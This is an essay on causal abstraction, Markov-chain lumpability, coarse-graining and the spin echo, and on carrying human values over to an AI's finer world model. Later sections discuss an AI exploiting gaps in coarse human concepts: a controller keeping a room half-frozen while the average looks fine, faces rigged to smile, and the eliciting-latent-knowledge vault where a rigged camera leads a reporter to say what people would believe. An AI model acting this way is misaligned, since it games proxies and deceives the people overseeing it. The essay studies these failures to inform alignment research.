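There are also no past proportions to use when a coarse value is itself new. If nobody had ever sold an expensive plan, there would be no mix of expensive plans to average over. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) raises this objection to defining an intervention on an aggregate by the observed distribution of its components, and points out that people often estimate causal effects because they are interested in interventions outside that distribution. Under such a definition, an aggregate will also wrongly appear to affect an outcome if its components have no influence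 on the outcome but share a common cause with it.

### Interventions outside the list

A uniform transformation holds for every distribution, but only for the interventions on the list. Suppose the list for the cholesterol model contains only interventions that set LDL and HDL to the same value a. The total is then 2a, and the heart disease score is 2a − a = a, plus noise. The coarse equation "score = ½ × total + noise" is therefore right in every context, and the transformation is uniform. If an AI develops a drug that raises LDL alone, the equation fails, even in a familiar context.

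*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves a general version of this for averages in linear models. Let unit i have weight wᵢ and effect βᵢ, and let sᵢ be the difference that switching between two permitted interventions makes to that unit. If the permitted differences form a linear space, an intervention on the average has a definite effect b exactly when

**Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b Σ wᵢsᵢ  for all permitted differences s**

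This always holds if people can only shift all units by the same amount, and b is then the weighted average of the individual effects. If they can change the units in any way, it holds only when all the effects are equal. A coarse model may therefore have worked because people had only crude tools, and it can fail when an AI uses finer ones.

Everyday aggregates behave the same way. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) considers ways to reduce the traffic on a road. A strict speed limit may send drivers onto other roads, while better public transport would not. Reducing traffic on the road therefore has no single effect on traffic elsewhere until the method is specified.

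They argue that even the direction of causation between aggregates can depend on the available actions. Their toy model has two separate pairs of variables. In the first, X₁ causes Y₁, with Y₁ = X₁. In the second, Y₂ causes X₂, with X₂ = Y₂. The coarse variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys.

Suppose people can act only on the first pair. If they raise X₁ by 2, both averages rise by 1. If they raise Y₁ by 2, only the Y average rises. They will conclude that the X average causes the Y average. People who can act only on the second pair will find the opposite, because raising Y₂ moves both averages and raising X₂ moves only the X average. An AI that gained access to the second pair could thus make the human's causal arrow point the wrong way without changing any equation in the detailed model. (These actions shift variables instead of fixing their values, so the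 example lies slightly outside the definitions of exact and uniform transformation.)

Sometimes a model makes wrong predictions whichever way its causal arrow points. Jørgensen and colleagues show this for their cholesterol model, assuming that any action which shifts a variable's distribution in the right way counts as an intervention on that variable. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease mispredicts the effect of raising LDL, as above. If the arrow is reversed, raising the disease score by 1 should raise total cholesterol by 1/6. But raising LDL by 1/2 also raises the score by 1, so it counts as an intervention on the score, and it raises total cholesterol by 1/2.

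It may also be hard to tell that an intervention is off the list. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the detailed model is a random number from 1 to 4, and the coarse model encodes it as two independent binary digits. With interventions that set the number, this is a τ-abstraction, so it holds under every distribution. Setting the number to 1 makes both digits 0. Somebody who notices only that the second digit is now always 0 may take this for an intervention on that digit alone and expect the first digit to remain random. They could work out that the action set both digits by applying Beckers and Halpern's translation rule, but this requires a detailed description of the action, which the human may not have. Similarly, "supply kind 2" looks to the human like "supply clean water", which was already on the list.

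### What the AI's model leaves out

Uniformity covers every context in the AI's model, but the world may contain states the model cannot represent. Suppose the plant produces a fourth kind of water, and the AI's instruments register it as kind 1. The state map will then classify it as clean, even if it harms people.

The AI's model may also lack a whole variable. Suppose kind 1 is safe only in iron pipes, and the AI's model has no variable for pipes because all pipes have always been iron. If the AI replaces them with plastic ones, kind 1 begins to make people ill, but both models still imply that people who drink it are well. If the state map counts kind 2 as dirty, the human's model is a uniform transformation of the AI's, and it remains one after the pipes change because both models are then wrong in the same way.

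A stricter definition of abstraction would not help here, because the fault is in the detailed model. The case of the lasting remedy is easier because the AI knows it has handed out the remedy and can add a variable for it, whereas it has no reason to suspect the pipes until people fall ill.

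## Do the concepts people use hold in every possible state?

Requiring an abstraction to be uniform would prevent some of these failures, but it would also rule out many concepts that people find useful. Mathematicians who study Markov chains have long distinguished between abstractions that hold for one distribution and those that hold for all of them. A *Markov chain* moves at random from state to state, and the probabilities of its next move depend only on its current state. If we merge some of the states and record only which merged state the chain is in, the resulting process may not be a Markov chain, because its next move may depend on details that the merging hides.

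### Strong and weak lumpability

A Markov chain is *strongly lumpable* for a given merging of its states if the coarse process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. It is *weakly lumpable* if the coarse process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* takes both definitions from Kemeny and Snell's 1960 monograph. The same distinction separates a uniform transformation, which must hold for every distribution, from one that holds only under a convenient distribution.

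There is a simple test for the strong property. Take two detailed states x and x′ with the same coarse label, and add up each one's probabilities of moving into a coarse state C. The totals must agree:

**Σ p(x, y) = Σ p(x′, y), summing over all y in C, for every coarse state C**

Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, applies this test to the Ehrenfest urn, a toy model of a gas spreading between two containers. At each step somebody picks one of N numbered balls at random and moves it to the other urn. The detailed state says where each ball is, and the coarse state is the number k of balls in the first urn. The model passes the test because k falls with probability k/N and rises with probability (N − k)/N, whichever balls are in the first urn. However many balls an AI swapped between the urns, the coarse predictions would remain correct as long as it kept k the same.

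The next chain fails the test. It has three states, and we merge states 1 and 2 into A and call state 3 B.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | Total to A | Total to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (in A) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| State 2 (in A) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| State 3 (B) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

State 1 moves to B with probability 0.2 and state 2 with probability 0.6, so "the probability of moving from A to B" has no single value. But the chain is weakly lumpable. *Lumpings of Algebraic Markov Chains arise from Subquotients* (2015) shows that it is sufficient for each coarse state to have a fixed mix of detailed states such that one step turns every mix into a combination of these mixes. An even mix of states 1 and 2 meets this condition. One step takes it to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), where states 1 and 2 are still equally likely, and state 3 goes to the same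 distribution. So if states 1 and 2 are equally likely at the start, A moves to B with probability 0.4, B stays put with probability 0.4, and the chain spends 40% of its time in B in the long run.

Someone who had watched only the coarse process would have good evidence for these figures. Now let an agent intervene whenever the chain is in A and put it in state 2 before the next step. The observer still sees A, so in coarse terms the agent has done nothing. If a is the probability of moving from A to B, the long-run share b of time in B satisfies b = a(1 − b) + 0.4b, which gives

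**b = a / (a + 0.6)**

With a = 0.6, the share rises from 40% to 50%. If the agent resets A to state 1 instead, a is 0.2 and the share falls to 25%.

The coarse model's error lasts only one step unless an agent keeps intervening. Rows 1 and 2 both divide their probability equally between states 1 and 2, so after one move the mix inside A is even again, wherever the chain started.

In some systems, a single action can make the old coarse model permanently wrong. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) describes a pentagon with its corners labelled 0 to 4. At each step it either stays still or turns by one corner, with equal probability, and an observer sees only the label at the top. The labels count down if the front is showing and up if the back is showing, and either way the observer sees a Markov chain. Turning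 the pentagon over about its vertical axis leaves the top label where it was but reverses the order of all later labels. No step of the chain turns the pentagon back over, so the order stays reversed.

If the observer doesn't know which side is showing, neither coarse chain is right. Someone who has just seen 0 followed by 1 knows that 0 cannot come next, while someone who has seen only the 1 cannot rule it out. So a concept may work in each of two situations and fail for a mixture of them.

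A card shuffle by Crane and colleagues shows how little randomness a weakly lumpable concept may depend on. The deck starts as Queen–Jack–Ace–King from the top, and the observer sees the top card after each shuffle. Each shuffle does one of four things with equal probability: it leaves the deck alone, or changes the order to King–Ace–Jack–Queen, Ace–Jack–King–Queen or Ace–King–Jack–Queen. From any other order, it rearranges the positions in the same four ways. A shuffle never brings the second card to the top, and it brings the third card to the top half of the time.

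Suppose that before the first shuffle someone tosses a coin and swaps the two middle cards if it lands heads. The observer then cannot tell which of them is in third place, so each has a probability of ¼ of coming up next, like the Queen and the King. This uncertainty persists through every shuffle, so each card has probability ¼ at every step, whatever came before. Without the coin toss, the cards seen earlier can help predict the next one. If the Queen has stayed on top for two shuffles, the deck has not changed, so the Jack is still second and cannot be next. A cheat who secretly fixes the order of two hidden cards therefore makes the coarse model's probabilities wrong.

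Strong lumpability is rare. Geiger (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, cites a theorem that for a given merging, the lumpable chains form a null set. In the three-state example, rows 1 and 2 would have to give B exactly the same probability, which has zero chance of happening if the rows are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Real systems can still qualify when symmetry forces the totals to be equal, as it does for the urn, but we shouldn't expect a concept to qualify without some such reason.

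Uniformity is even stricter than strong lumpability if the allowed interventions include putting the chain in each detailed state and these translate to setting its coarse state. Strong lumpability has to hold for every starting distribution with the transition probabilities fixed, while uniformity has to hold for every distribution of the exogenous variables, including those that supply the randomness. Suppose that states 1 and 2 both moved to B with probability ½, but state 1 moved when a coin landed heads and state 2 when the same coin landed tails. The chain would be strongly lumpable because the two probabilities are equal. But in the context "heads", the chain would move to B if put in state 1 and not if put in state 2. Both interventions translate to the same coarse intervention, so no coarse context can match both results.

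Weak lumpability is more common, and it is useful in science. Feret, Koeppl and colleagues (2010), in *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems*, study models of signalling inside cells, where proteins bind to one another in so many combinations that one model has 2,768 molecular species and 42,956 reactions. They merge species into aggregates and prove that their method gives a weakly lumpable chain. Requiring strong lumpability might rule out this simplification.

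### Thermodynamics and the spin echo

In the urn model, the randomness comes from the draw. Nothing in a classical gas is random in this way, because the positions and velocities of its molecules at one moment determine everything that follows. Whether the gas will behave as thermodynamics predicts therefore depends only on those positions and velocities.

Physicists group detailed states that look alike on a large scale into *macrostates*. The *entropy* of a macrostate is the logarithm of its size, up to a constant. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) states the second law of thermodynamics as a claim about most of the detailed states in a macrostate that is out of equilibrium: a system that starts in one of them moves to larger and larger macrostates until it reaches equilibrium, apart from brief, shallow dips in entropy.

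The second law of thermodynamics cannot hold for every molecular state, as Josef Loschmidt pointed out in the nineteenth century. If a gas spreads from the left half of a box to fill the whole box, and the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, the gas will retrace its path and gather in the left half again. Just after the reversal, however, it looks like any other evenly spread gas. A human model in which evenly spread gas stays evenly spread has no context that matches this one, so it is not a uniform transformation of the molecular model, although it is right about nearly every state. According to *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior* (2007), the fraction of states that lead to a fall in entropy goes to zero as the number of particles grows.

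Nobody knows how to reverse the velocities of the molecules in a gas, but in 1950 Erwin Hahn did something very similar with magnetism. *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered* (Lavis, 2004) explains how it works. Hydrogen nuclei behave like small magnets, or *spins*, that rotate in a magnetic field. The field varies slightly across the sample, so the spins rotate at slightly different speeds.

1. At time 0 all the spins point the same way, at angle 0, and the sample is magnetised.
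2. By time τ, a spin with speed ω has turned through an angle ωτ. The speeds differ, so the spins now point in all directions and the magnetisation has vanished.
3. A magnetic pulse reflects every spin, turning each angle ωτ into −ωτ.
4. The spins go on rotating as before. After another interval τ, each has added ωτ to −ωτ and is back at 0.

The last step holds for any ω, so all the spins line up again at the same moment and the magnetisation returns, which is called the *spin echo*. Lavis simulated 500 spins with speeds between 0.75 and 1.25 and a pulse at time 100. The magnetisation quickly fell from 1 to small fluctuations around 0, then returned to full strength at time 200.

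The magnetisation along the original direction is the average of cos θ over the spins, and cos(−θ) = cos θ, so the pulse does not change it. In a model with only this variable, the pulse does nothing, like moving the three-state chain from state 1 to state 2. Two samples may both have zero magnetisation, yet only one will become magnetised again. *Information in statistical physics* identifies the missing detail as a correlation between each spin's direction and the local field strength. The entropy associated with the magnetisation rises to its maximum and then falls back to zero, even though the order was present throughout.

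Physicists and philosophers disagree about what the spin echo implies for coarse descriptions. John Blatt argued in 1959 that such descriptions rest on the assumption that we can't make finer measurements, and that the spin echo refutes this assumption because an experimenter can access the finer detail with large-scale equipment. He concluded that coarse-graining cannot be the basis of statistical mechanics. Katinka Ridderbos and Michael Redhead revived the argument in 1998. According to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), they held that the coarse entropy is still at its maximum when the echo arrives, so the echo is "completely miraculous" from a coarse-grained perspective.

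Lavis rejects both arguments. He thinks the purpose of coarse-graining is to distinguish the large scale from the small, which we would need to do even with perfect instruments. He also thinks the echo looks miraculous only if one coarse-grains in the wrong way. If one follows every spin and coarse-grains the result at each moment, the coarse-grained entropy falls again after the pulse. If one instead coarse-grains the state, calculates forward from only what is left and coarse-grains again, the entropy never falls, and the calculation misses the echo.

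This seems a fair defence of coarse-graining as a way for a physicist to describe a system she can also calculate in detail. It is less reassuring for someone who has only the coarse model. An AI that tracks the spins can foresee the echo by coarsening its own detailed predictions, but the human can't foresee it because she has to calculate forward from the coarse state.

Ridderbos and Redhead thought the spin echo does not break the second law, because the system does not return to low entropy spontaneously. Lavis replies that every experiment starts by preparing a system and then lets it evolve spontaneously. He thinks the echo violates the law if entropy is supposed to be certain to rise, but illustrates it well if a rise is only highly probable. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) attributes the apparent violation to the choice of macrostates. If the macrostates also specify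 how the spins correlate with the positions of their molecules, entropy does not fall.

Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, offers a different justification for coarse-graining. As *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) summarises it, a coarse description is justified when it reveals large-scale behaviour that follows its own laws, roughly in the sense that the coarse variables form a Markov process. Robertson rejects imprecise measurement as the justification because it would make irreversibility an illusion or a fact about us. Her account suits the present problem better than the one Blatt attacked. On her account, an AI with much better instruments than ours would make temperature a useless concept only if it acted on what it measured in ways that stopped the coarse variables from following their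 own laws.

### Energy, fluids and a half-frozen room

The same difficulty arises with causal models of ordinary things. Beckers and Halpern consider an object in the earth's gravitational field. The detailed model has variables for the object's velocity v, height h and mass m, each with its own exogenous variable. The coarse model has two variables, the kinetic energy ½mv² and the potential energy 9.81mh. Both energies are among the most successful concepts in physics, so one would hope they qualify.

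The concepts of kinetic and potential energy do not hold in every possible state if one may intervene on the mass. Under the translation rule for τ-abstraction, the state map determines the intervention map, so the translation of an intervention on the mass depends on which coarse states remain possible once the mass is fixed. All of them do, because a suitable velocity and height will produce any pair of energies. "Set the mass to m" therefore translates to "do nothing". But an object of 1 kg that moves at 1 m/s at a height of 1 m has energies of 0.5 and 9.81 joules, and setting its mass to 2 kg changes them to 1 and 19.62 joules. The coarse model would have to give both pairs in the same context with no intervention, which is impossible.

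Beckers and Halpern solve this by disallowing interventions on the mass alone. They still allow the empty intervention, which changes nothing, and interventions that set velocity, height and mass together, which translate to setting both the kinetic and the potential energy. The energy model is then a τ-abstraction. One could also allow interventions that stop the object, because these translate to setting the kinetic energy to 0 and leave the potential energy unchanged.

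The remedy makes the model correct by shortening the list, but people and machines can still change masses. Loading a moving lorry, for example, changes its mass and therefore its energies. To describe this in the coarse model, one must know the lorry's velocity and height and treat the loading as an intervention that sets all three variables. Someone who knows only the energies cannot do the translation.

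Another of their examples fails a stricter requirement, but the only loss is that the coarse variables cannot be set independently. On a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, these variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Some pairs of counts are therefore impossible, so this is not a strong τ-abstraction, which would need a counterpart for every coarse intervention. It is still a τ-abstraction, and the counts are right for every pattern of pixels.

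In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth calls a fluid model of many small colliding particles his "go-to example" of an abstraction that changes the basic variables. One can describe the particles by tracking each one or by recording the density of mass and momentum at each place. He argues that the fluid model matches the second description piece by piece but not the first, because the particles in a given patch of fluid keep changing. He withdrew the example in a later comment, saying that the step from particles to fluid is not a τ-abstraction at all. This made him think that the definition applies much less widely than he had first believed.

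He doesn't explain what goes wrong, but presumably it is the problem Loschmidt raised. Many arrangements of particles have the same density and momentum at every place, and the equations of fluid flow are right for nearly all of them, but not all. A definition that excludes fluids because of these few exceptions is stricter than the standard people normally apply to a useful concept.

A reader of the same post objects with an example about temperature. Suppose someone freezes half of a comfortable room and heats the other half, keeping the average kinetic energy of the air the same. With equal amounts of air at −60 °C and 100 °C, for example, the average would be 20 °C. In a model whose only variable is the average temperature, nothing has changed, although nobody in the room would be comfortable. The reader thinks our concept of temperature need not cover this case, because we should average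 over the detailed interventions that are likely to lie behind a given coarse one, and nobody is likely to heat a room this way.

### Are such states too rare to matter?

This reply can draw on *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, which puts the share of a gas's detailed states that lie outside equilibrium at around 10 to the power −10²⁰. Nobody would expect such an improbable state from past experience, and a concept that is right about all the others seems as good as anyone could want.

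But the small number measures these states' volume in the space of detailed states, and volume is a poor guide to what an agent can bring about. These states include every one in which the gas is confined to the left half of its box, and anyone with a piston can confine it there. Similarly, 100 balls moving at random are all in the first urn only once every 2¹⁰⁰ steps on average, or about 10³⁰, but a person who finds them evenly divided can put them all there in fifty moves.

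Chakraborty derives a formula that makes the dependence on preparation explicit. Take any sequence of detailed states of the urn and the same sequence in reverse. Given their respective starting states, the two are equally probable. Their overall probabilities therefore differ only by the ratio

**ρ₀(start of the forward sequence) / ρ_T(start of the reversed sequence)**

where ρ₀ and ρ_T are the distributions from which someone prepares the two experiments. So the reason we see gases spread and never see them gather lies in how they start. Chakraborty notes that the low-entropy starts in laboratories come from external preparation. If an AI does the preparing, the old figures for how rare a state is may no longer apply.

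Even so, some exceptional states are harder to produce than others. Lavis thinks that states of falling entropy are hard to prepare because there are so few of them. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the states of a gas in half a box are also scarce, yet a piston can easily produce them. The amount of detail an agent must control matters more. A piston acts on all the molecules alike, whereas reversing a gas would mean giving each molecule a particular velocity. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Software in the natural world* that it is easy to raise the average temperature of a glass of water but almost impossible to set the momentum of one chosen molecule.

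States that depend on fine detail are also fragile. In another of Lavis's simulations, small random changes to the spins' speeds after the pulse prevented the echo. If a spin's speed is off by 0.01, its angle will be off by one radian after 100 units of time. Errors grow much faster in a gas because its molecules collide. Even a very capable AI therefore probably would not make the air in a room gather in one corner by adjusting its molecules, and people probably lose little by using a model that ignores this possibility.

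The spin echo is a reason not to rely too heavily on exceptional states being hard to produce. In 1950, Hahn showed that a single pulse, the same for every spin, could realign a vast number of scattered spins. He didn't need to know where each one pointed, because the spins' own motion had stored the required correlations. Before then, it might have seemed that this knowledge was necessary. People are not good at telling in advance whether an exceptional state needs impossible precision or only a clever trick.

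A heater and a refrigeration unit are enough to produce the half-frozen room, and an AI could have an ordinary reason to use them unevenly. Suppose a building's controller has to keep the average temperature at 20 °C as cheaply as possible. If the south side is easy to heat and the north side loses heat quickly, the cheapest solution may be 35 °C on one side and 5 °C on the other. The air would mix if left alone, and the error would fade as it does in the three-state chain, but the controller has a reason to maintain the difference. Averaging over likely interventions helps only if the weights reflect what this controller will do. If they are based on how people have heated rooms in the past, the controller's solution will get almost no weight.

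The reply is therefore convincing about the gas that gathers in a corner, but not about the room. If we required a concept to hold in every possible state, we would have to give up temperature and fluid flow because of states that probably nobody will ever produce. But requiring it to hold only in the states people have usually met would let the controller's building count as comfortable. The exceptions that matter are those that some agent can bring about and has a reason to maintain. Their number grows with the agent's abilities, and the people who use the concepts may not be able to list them.

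## What has to hold for human values to carry over to new states?

How strict an abstraction must be depends on its purpose. Here the purpose is *value transfer*, which uses people's preferences over coarse states to rank the detailed states in an AI's model. The simplest method gives each detailed state s the utility of the coarse state it counts as:

**U_L(s) = U_H(τ(s))**

U_H is the human's utility function over coarse states. In the water example, if people give (clean, well) a utility of 1 and (dirty, ill) a utility of 0, the AI gives 1 to (1, well) and 0 to (3, ill). *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed the same composition for an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one.

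If kind 2 counts as clean, the state (2, ill) becomes (clean, ill). That combination seems impossible, so people may never have decided what it is worth. Someone who wants clean water only for health would give it 0, and the wrong label would do no harm. But someone who has come to want clean water for itself would give it a higher value.

The composition also requires people to have a utility function over coarse states. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they don't, because human value judgements come from many mostly implicit mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. One can partly answer this objection by including the context in the coarse state and carrying over only the comparisons people can make. But if people value something that their coarse states leave out, the state map can't carry it over.

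### Ranking, forecasting and finding the map

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes a dilemma for an AI that tries to help a human. If the AI uses the human's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses its own, the variables the human cares about may be undefined. Value transfer is meant to avoid this dilemma by predicting with the AI's model and evaluating with the human's categories. This involves three tasks, which place different requirements on the abstraction.

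To rank two detailed states, we need only a state map that is right at those states and a utility for the coarse states they map to. We don't need the human's equations. Suppose someone has taken the lasting remedy, drinks kind 3 and stays well. The human's model implies that this cannot happen, but the state map still sends it to (dirty, well), and anyone who values health can rank that above (dirty, ill). But the ranking fails for the half-frozen room, because the state map is wrong there and gives a comfortable temperature.

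Forecasting how good an action will be is more demanding if people do it with their own model. For an action i, the two forecasts are

- AI's model: Σ Pr_L[i](s) × U_H(τ(s)), summing over detailed states s
- human's model: Σ Pr_H[ω(i)](h) × U_H(h), summing over coarse states h

If we group the detailed states by their coarse labels, the AI's sum becomes the average of U_H under τ(Pr_L[i]). So the forecasts agree whenever τ(Pr_L[i]) = Pr_H[ω(i)]. This is the exactness equation for a single action, under the distribution in force when someone takes it, so the two models can still disagree about other actions.

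The people who have to approve an AI's plans need this agreement, even though an AI that forecasts with its own model does not. Suppose they value only health and the AI proposes to supply kind 2. The AI correctly computes a utility of 0, but the people expect clean water, good health and a utility of 1.

Both tasks require an existing state map. Finding one requires evidence that favours it over the alternatives, and past agreement between the models may not provide that evidence.

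### Which label should kind 2 get?

Before the plant exists, two state maps are on offer. They agree about kinds 1 and 3 and differ only about kind 2.

| | Kind 2 counts as clean | Kind 2 counts as dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Fits every past observation | Yes | Yes |
| Exact under the past distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Coarsened outcome if the source delivers kind 2 | (clean, ill), impossible in the human's model | (dirty, ill) |
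| Uniform | No | Yes |
| Utility of kind 2 to someone who values clean water for itself | 1 | 0 |

More data of the same sort would not help, because none of it would involve kind 2. With ten unseen kinds of water, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 state maps would fit the past equally well. Of the two maps in the table, however, uniformity selects the "dirty" one.

*implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle about any such success. If a narrow set of human answers to factual questions is enough to find the map, and finding it requires an understanding of our values, where did the information about our values come from? In the water example, the fact that kind 2 makes people ill came from the AI's model, and we supplied the assumption that "clean" should go on meaning whatever keeps the human's equations true.

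Either of these can be wrong. If the AI mistakenly believed that kind 2 was harmless, uniformity would select "clean". The assumption about meaning also overrides what people would say on sight, since anyone shown a glass of kind 2 would call it clean. That seems right for people who want clean water for their health, but it would be wrong for a photographer who wants water that looks clear.

### Ontological crises

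An agent faces what de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal is no longer well defined. Suppose programmers use classical physics to give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. In their model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal is no longer defined. Defining goals in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the problem, because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build agents care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

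His models have a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the agent between them with certain probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. The map φ sends every state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes the other way, though it need not be a true inverse. The two maps are good if one can

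1. start from a state in the new model and translate it into the old one with φ,
2. predict the result of an action in the old model,
3. translate the result back with φ⁻¹, and
4. arrive close to what the new model predicts directly.

The same should work with the models swapped, and the two models should also agree on sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to minimize the total discrepancy.

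In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns the corridor has five locations. The best of ten runs matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle location with an almost even mixture of the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

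The same φ gives a less obvious answer if the agent's goal was to stand in the old third location. The new fourth location then has a utility of 1, and the new middle one has about 0.5. The 0.5 reflects uncertainty about which old location the middle one corresponds to, which the procedure does not resolve.

The total discrepancy counts every hidden state equally, no matter how rarely the agent visits it. In this respect the procedure is closer to uniformity than to exactness under past experience, but a poor match at one state can remain if fixing it would make the matches at other states worse.

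By design, φ depends only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. Suppose that both models also include a coin under the floor that affects neither movement nor sensors, and that the agent's goal is for the coin to show heads. Exchanging heads and tails in both maps leaves the discrepancy unchanged, so the procedure cannot determine which new state satisfies the goal. De Blanc mentions the related open problem of how an agent should extend a utility function that its programmers have specified for only some of the states.

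### Where causal structure gives out

Uniformity has the same limitation as structural matching. Suppose the human's model distinguishes spring water from factory water. Both keep people well, but people prefer spring water. An AI's plant then produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of spring water. The human's model is a uniform transformation of the AI's whether the state map counts the copy as spring water or factory water, because both labels correctly lead to "well". The two maps differ only in whether they treat the copy as worth as much as the original, and some people would say it isn't.

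The choice is just as open when the thing people value has no effects in their model. *The Pointers Problem* argues that even an ideally rational agent's behaviour leaves its values badly underdetermined. Wentworth cares about the happiness of people he will never meet, but we can't infer this from his choices if they don't affect those people.

Suppose a background variable in the human's model sets the happiness of some strangers, and no other variable depends on their happiness. If an AI keeps them in a drugged contentment that nobody has experienced, labeling them either "happy" or "unhappy" gives a uniform transformation, because the context map can send the new context to whichever human context matches the label. The equations would narrow the choice if the human's model also contained causes of happiness, such as friendship and freedom. But then someone would have to decide what counts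 as friendship in the new state.

Uniformity can single out the wrong map. Wentworth notes that people care about what goes on inside things that look the same, such as whether a smiling face is really a rictus grin. Suppose the AI's model has three conditions for a person: happy, sad, and rigged, in which a device holds the face in a smile. Happy and rigged people smile, and sad people frown. In the human's model, happy people smile and unhappy people frown. Counting rigged people as unhappy would produce an unhappy person who smiles, which the human's equations rule out, so the human's model is a uniform abstraction of the AI's only if rigged people are labeled "happy".

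A richer human model would catch this case, because happy people also talk and act differently from miserable ones. But an AI could also imitate each effect that people add to their model, and a state in which it imitates all of them will again count as happy.

### What is there and what people would believe

People's judgements are another source of evidence about the state map, and they can mislead in a similar way. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of them, a genocide is under way in a remote country. The person ranks these worlds low when mass graves appear in the news, but otherwise fails to notice the killing. The AI may then conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

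*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People train a *reporter* to read the AI's internal variables and answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?". They can check its answers only in cases simple enough for them to be sure what happened.

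At least two reporters would pass this training perfectly. The *direct translator* is a state map that computes each human variable from the AI's variables. For example, if the AI keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the translator searches the record for the diamond and reports its location in human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers in every training case, but different answers once the AI finds a plan that makes the video misleading.

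The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The models may differ because the AI represents the world as atoms while people think in solid objects. The AI might also use higher-level concepts than ours, and predict social trends without representing what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch that fits neither description, in which the AI's concepts may not be recognisable as abstractions at all.

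Preferring the simpler reporter doesn't solve the problem either. The human simulator has to contain the human's model, which doesn't grow with the AI's model. The direct translator may have to, so beyond some point a preference for simplicity favours the simulator. Penalising reporters that wait for the predicted video also leaves the problem unsolved. If a thief rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, it is clear that people will see nothing wrong while it is still unclear whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that tries to answer early can then base its answer on what people will see instead of on whether the diamond is safe.

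Uniformity separates the direct translator from the human simulator in a small model. The AI's model has variables for the diamond (present or gone), the camera (honest or rigged) and the video. An honest camera shows what is there, and a rigged one always shows a diamond. The human's model has the same variables and equations. The direct translator copies all three values. The human simulator uses only the video, so it reports whatever the video shows and always reports the camera as honest. But if doing nothing is the only allowed intervention, both maps are uniform, because every state they report is possible in the human's model.

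If the intervention "take the diamond" is allowed, the simulator isn't uniform. The diamond can start out present in two contexts, one with an honest camera and one with a rigged camera. Without the theft, the simulator's output is the same for both: diamond present, camera honest, diamond on video. Only one human context produces that state, so both contexts must be paired with it. After the theft, the simulator's output has the diamond gone in the first context and present in the second. One human context can't give both results under the same translated intervention, so only the direct translator is uniform.

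This result depends on knowing the AI's causal model and on allowing an intervention that removes the diamond while the camera is rigged. It also requires the human's model to include the camera. Without that variable, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone but visible on the video. The human's equations would rule this out, so neither map would be uniform. People understand that cameras can mislead, as Christiano and colleagues point out, but the human's model may not include a variable for every way an AI could deceive people.

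### Natural latents

If the world largely determines which concepts a mind forms, people and AIs may share many of them. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that sharing them would make it easier to express human values in an AI's model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which one mind's concept must be a function of another's.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a *latent* variable, one that the agent infers instead of observing directly. We can take Alice to be the human, with latent Λ_A, and Bob to be the AI, with latent Λ_B. The theorem uses three conditions:

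- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- *Mediation*: in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ_A, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. When agreement and mediation hold, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is also redundant.

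Redundancy is enough because it gives Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. For any fixed value of Λ_B, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Λ_B allows only one value of Λ_A. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both satisfy mediation trivially, so Alice's latent has to be a function of each.

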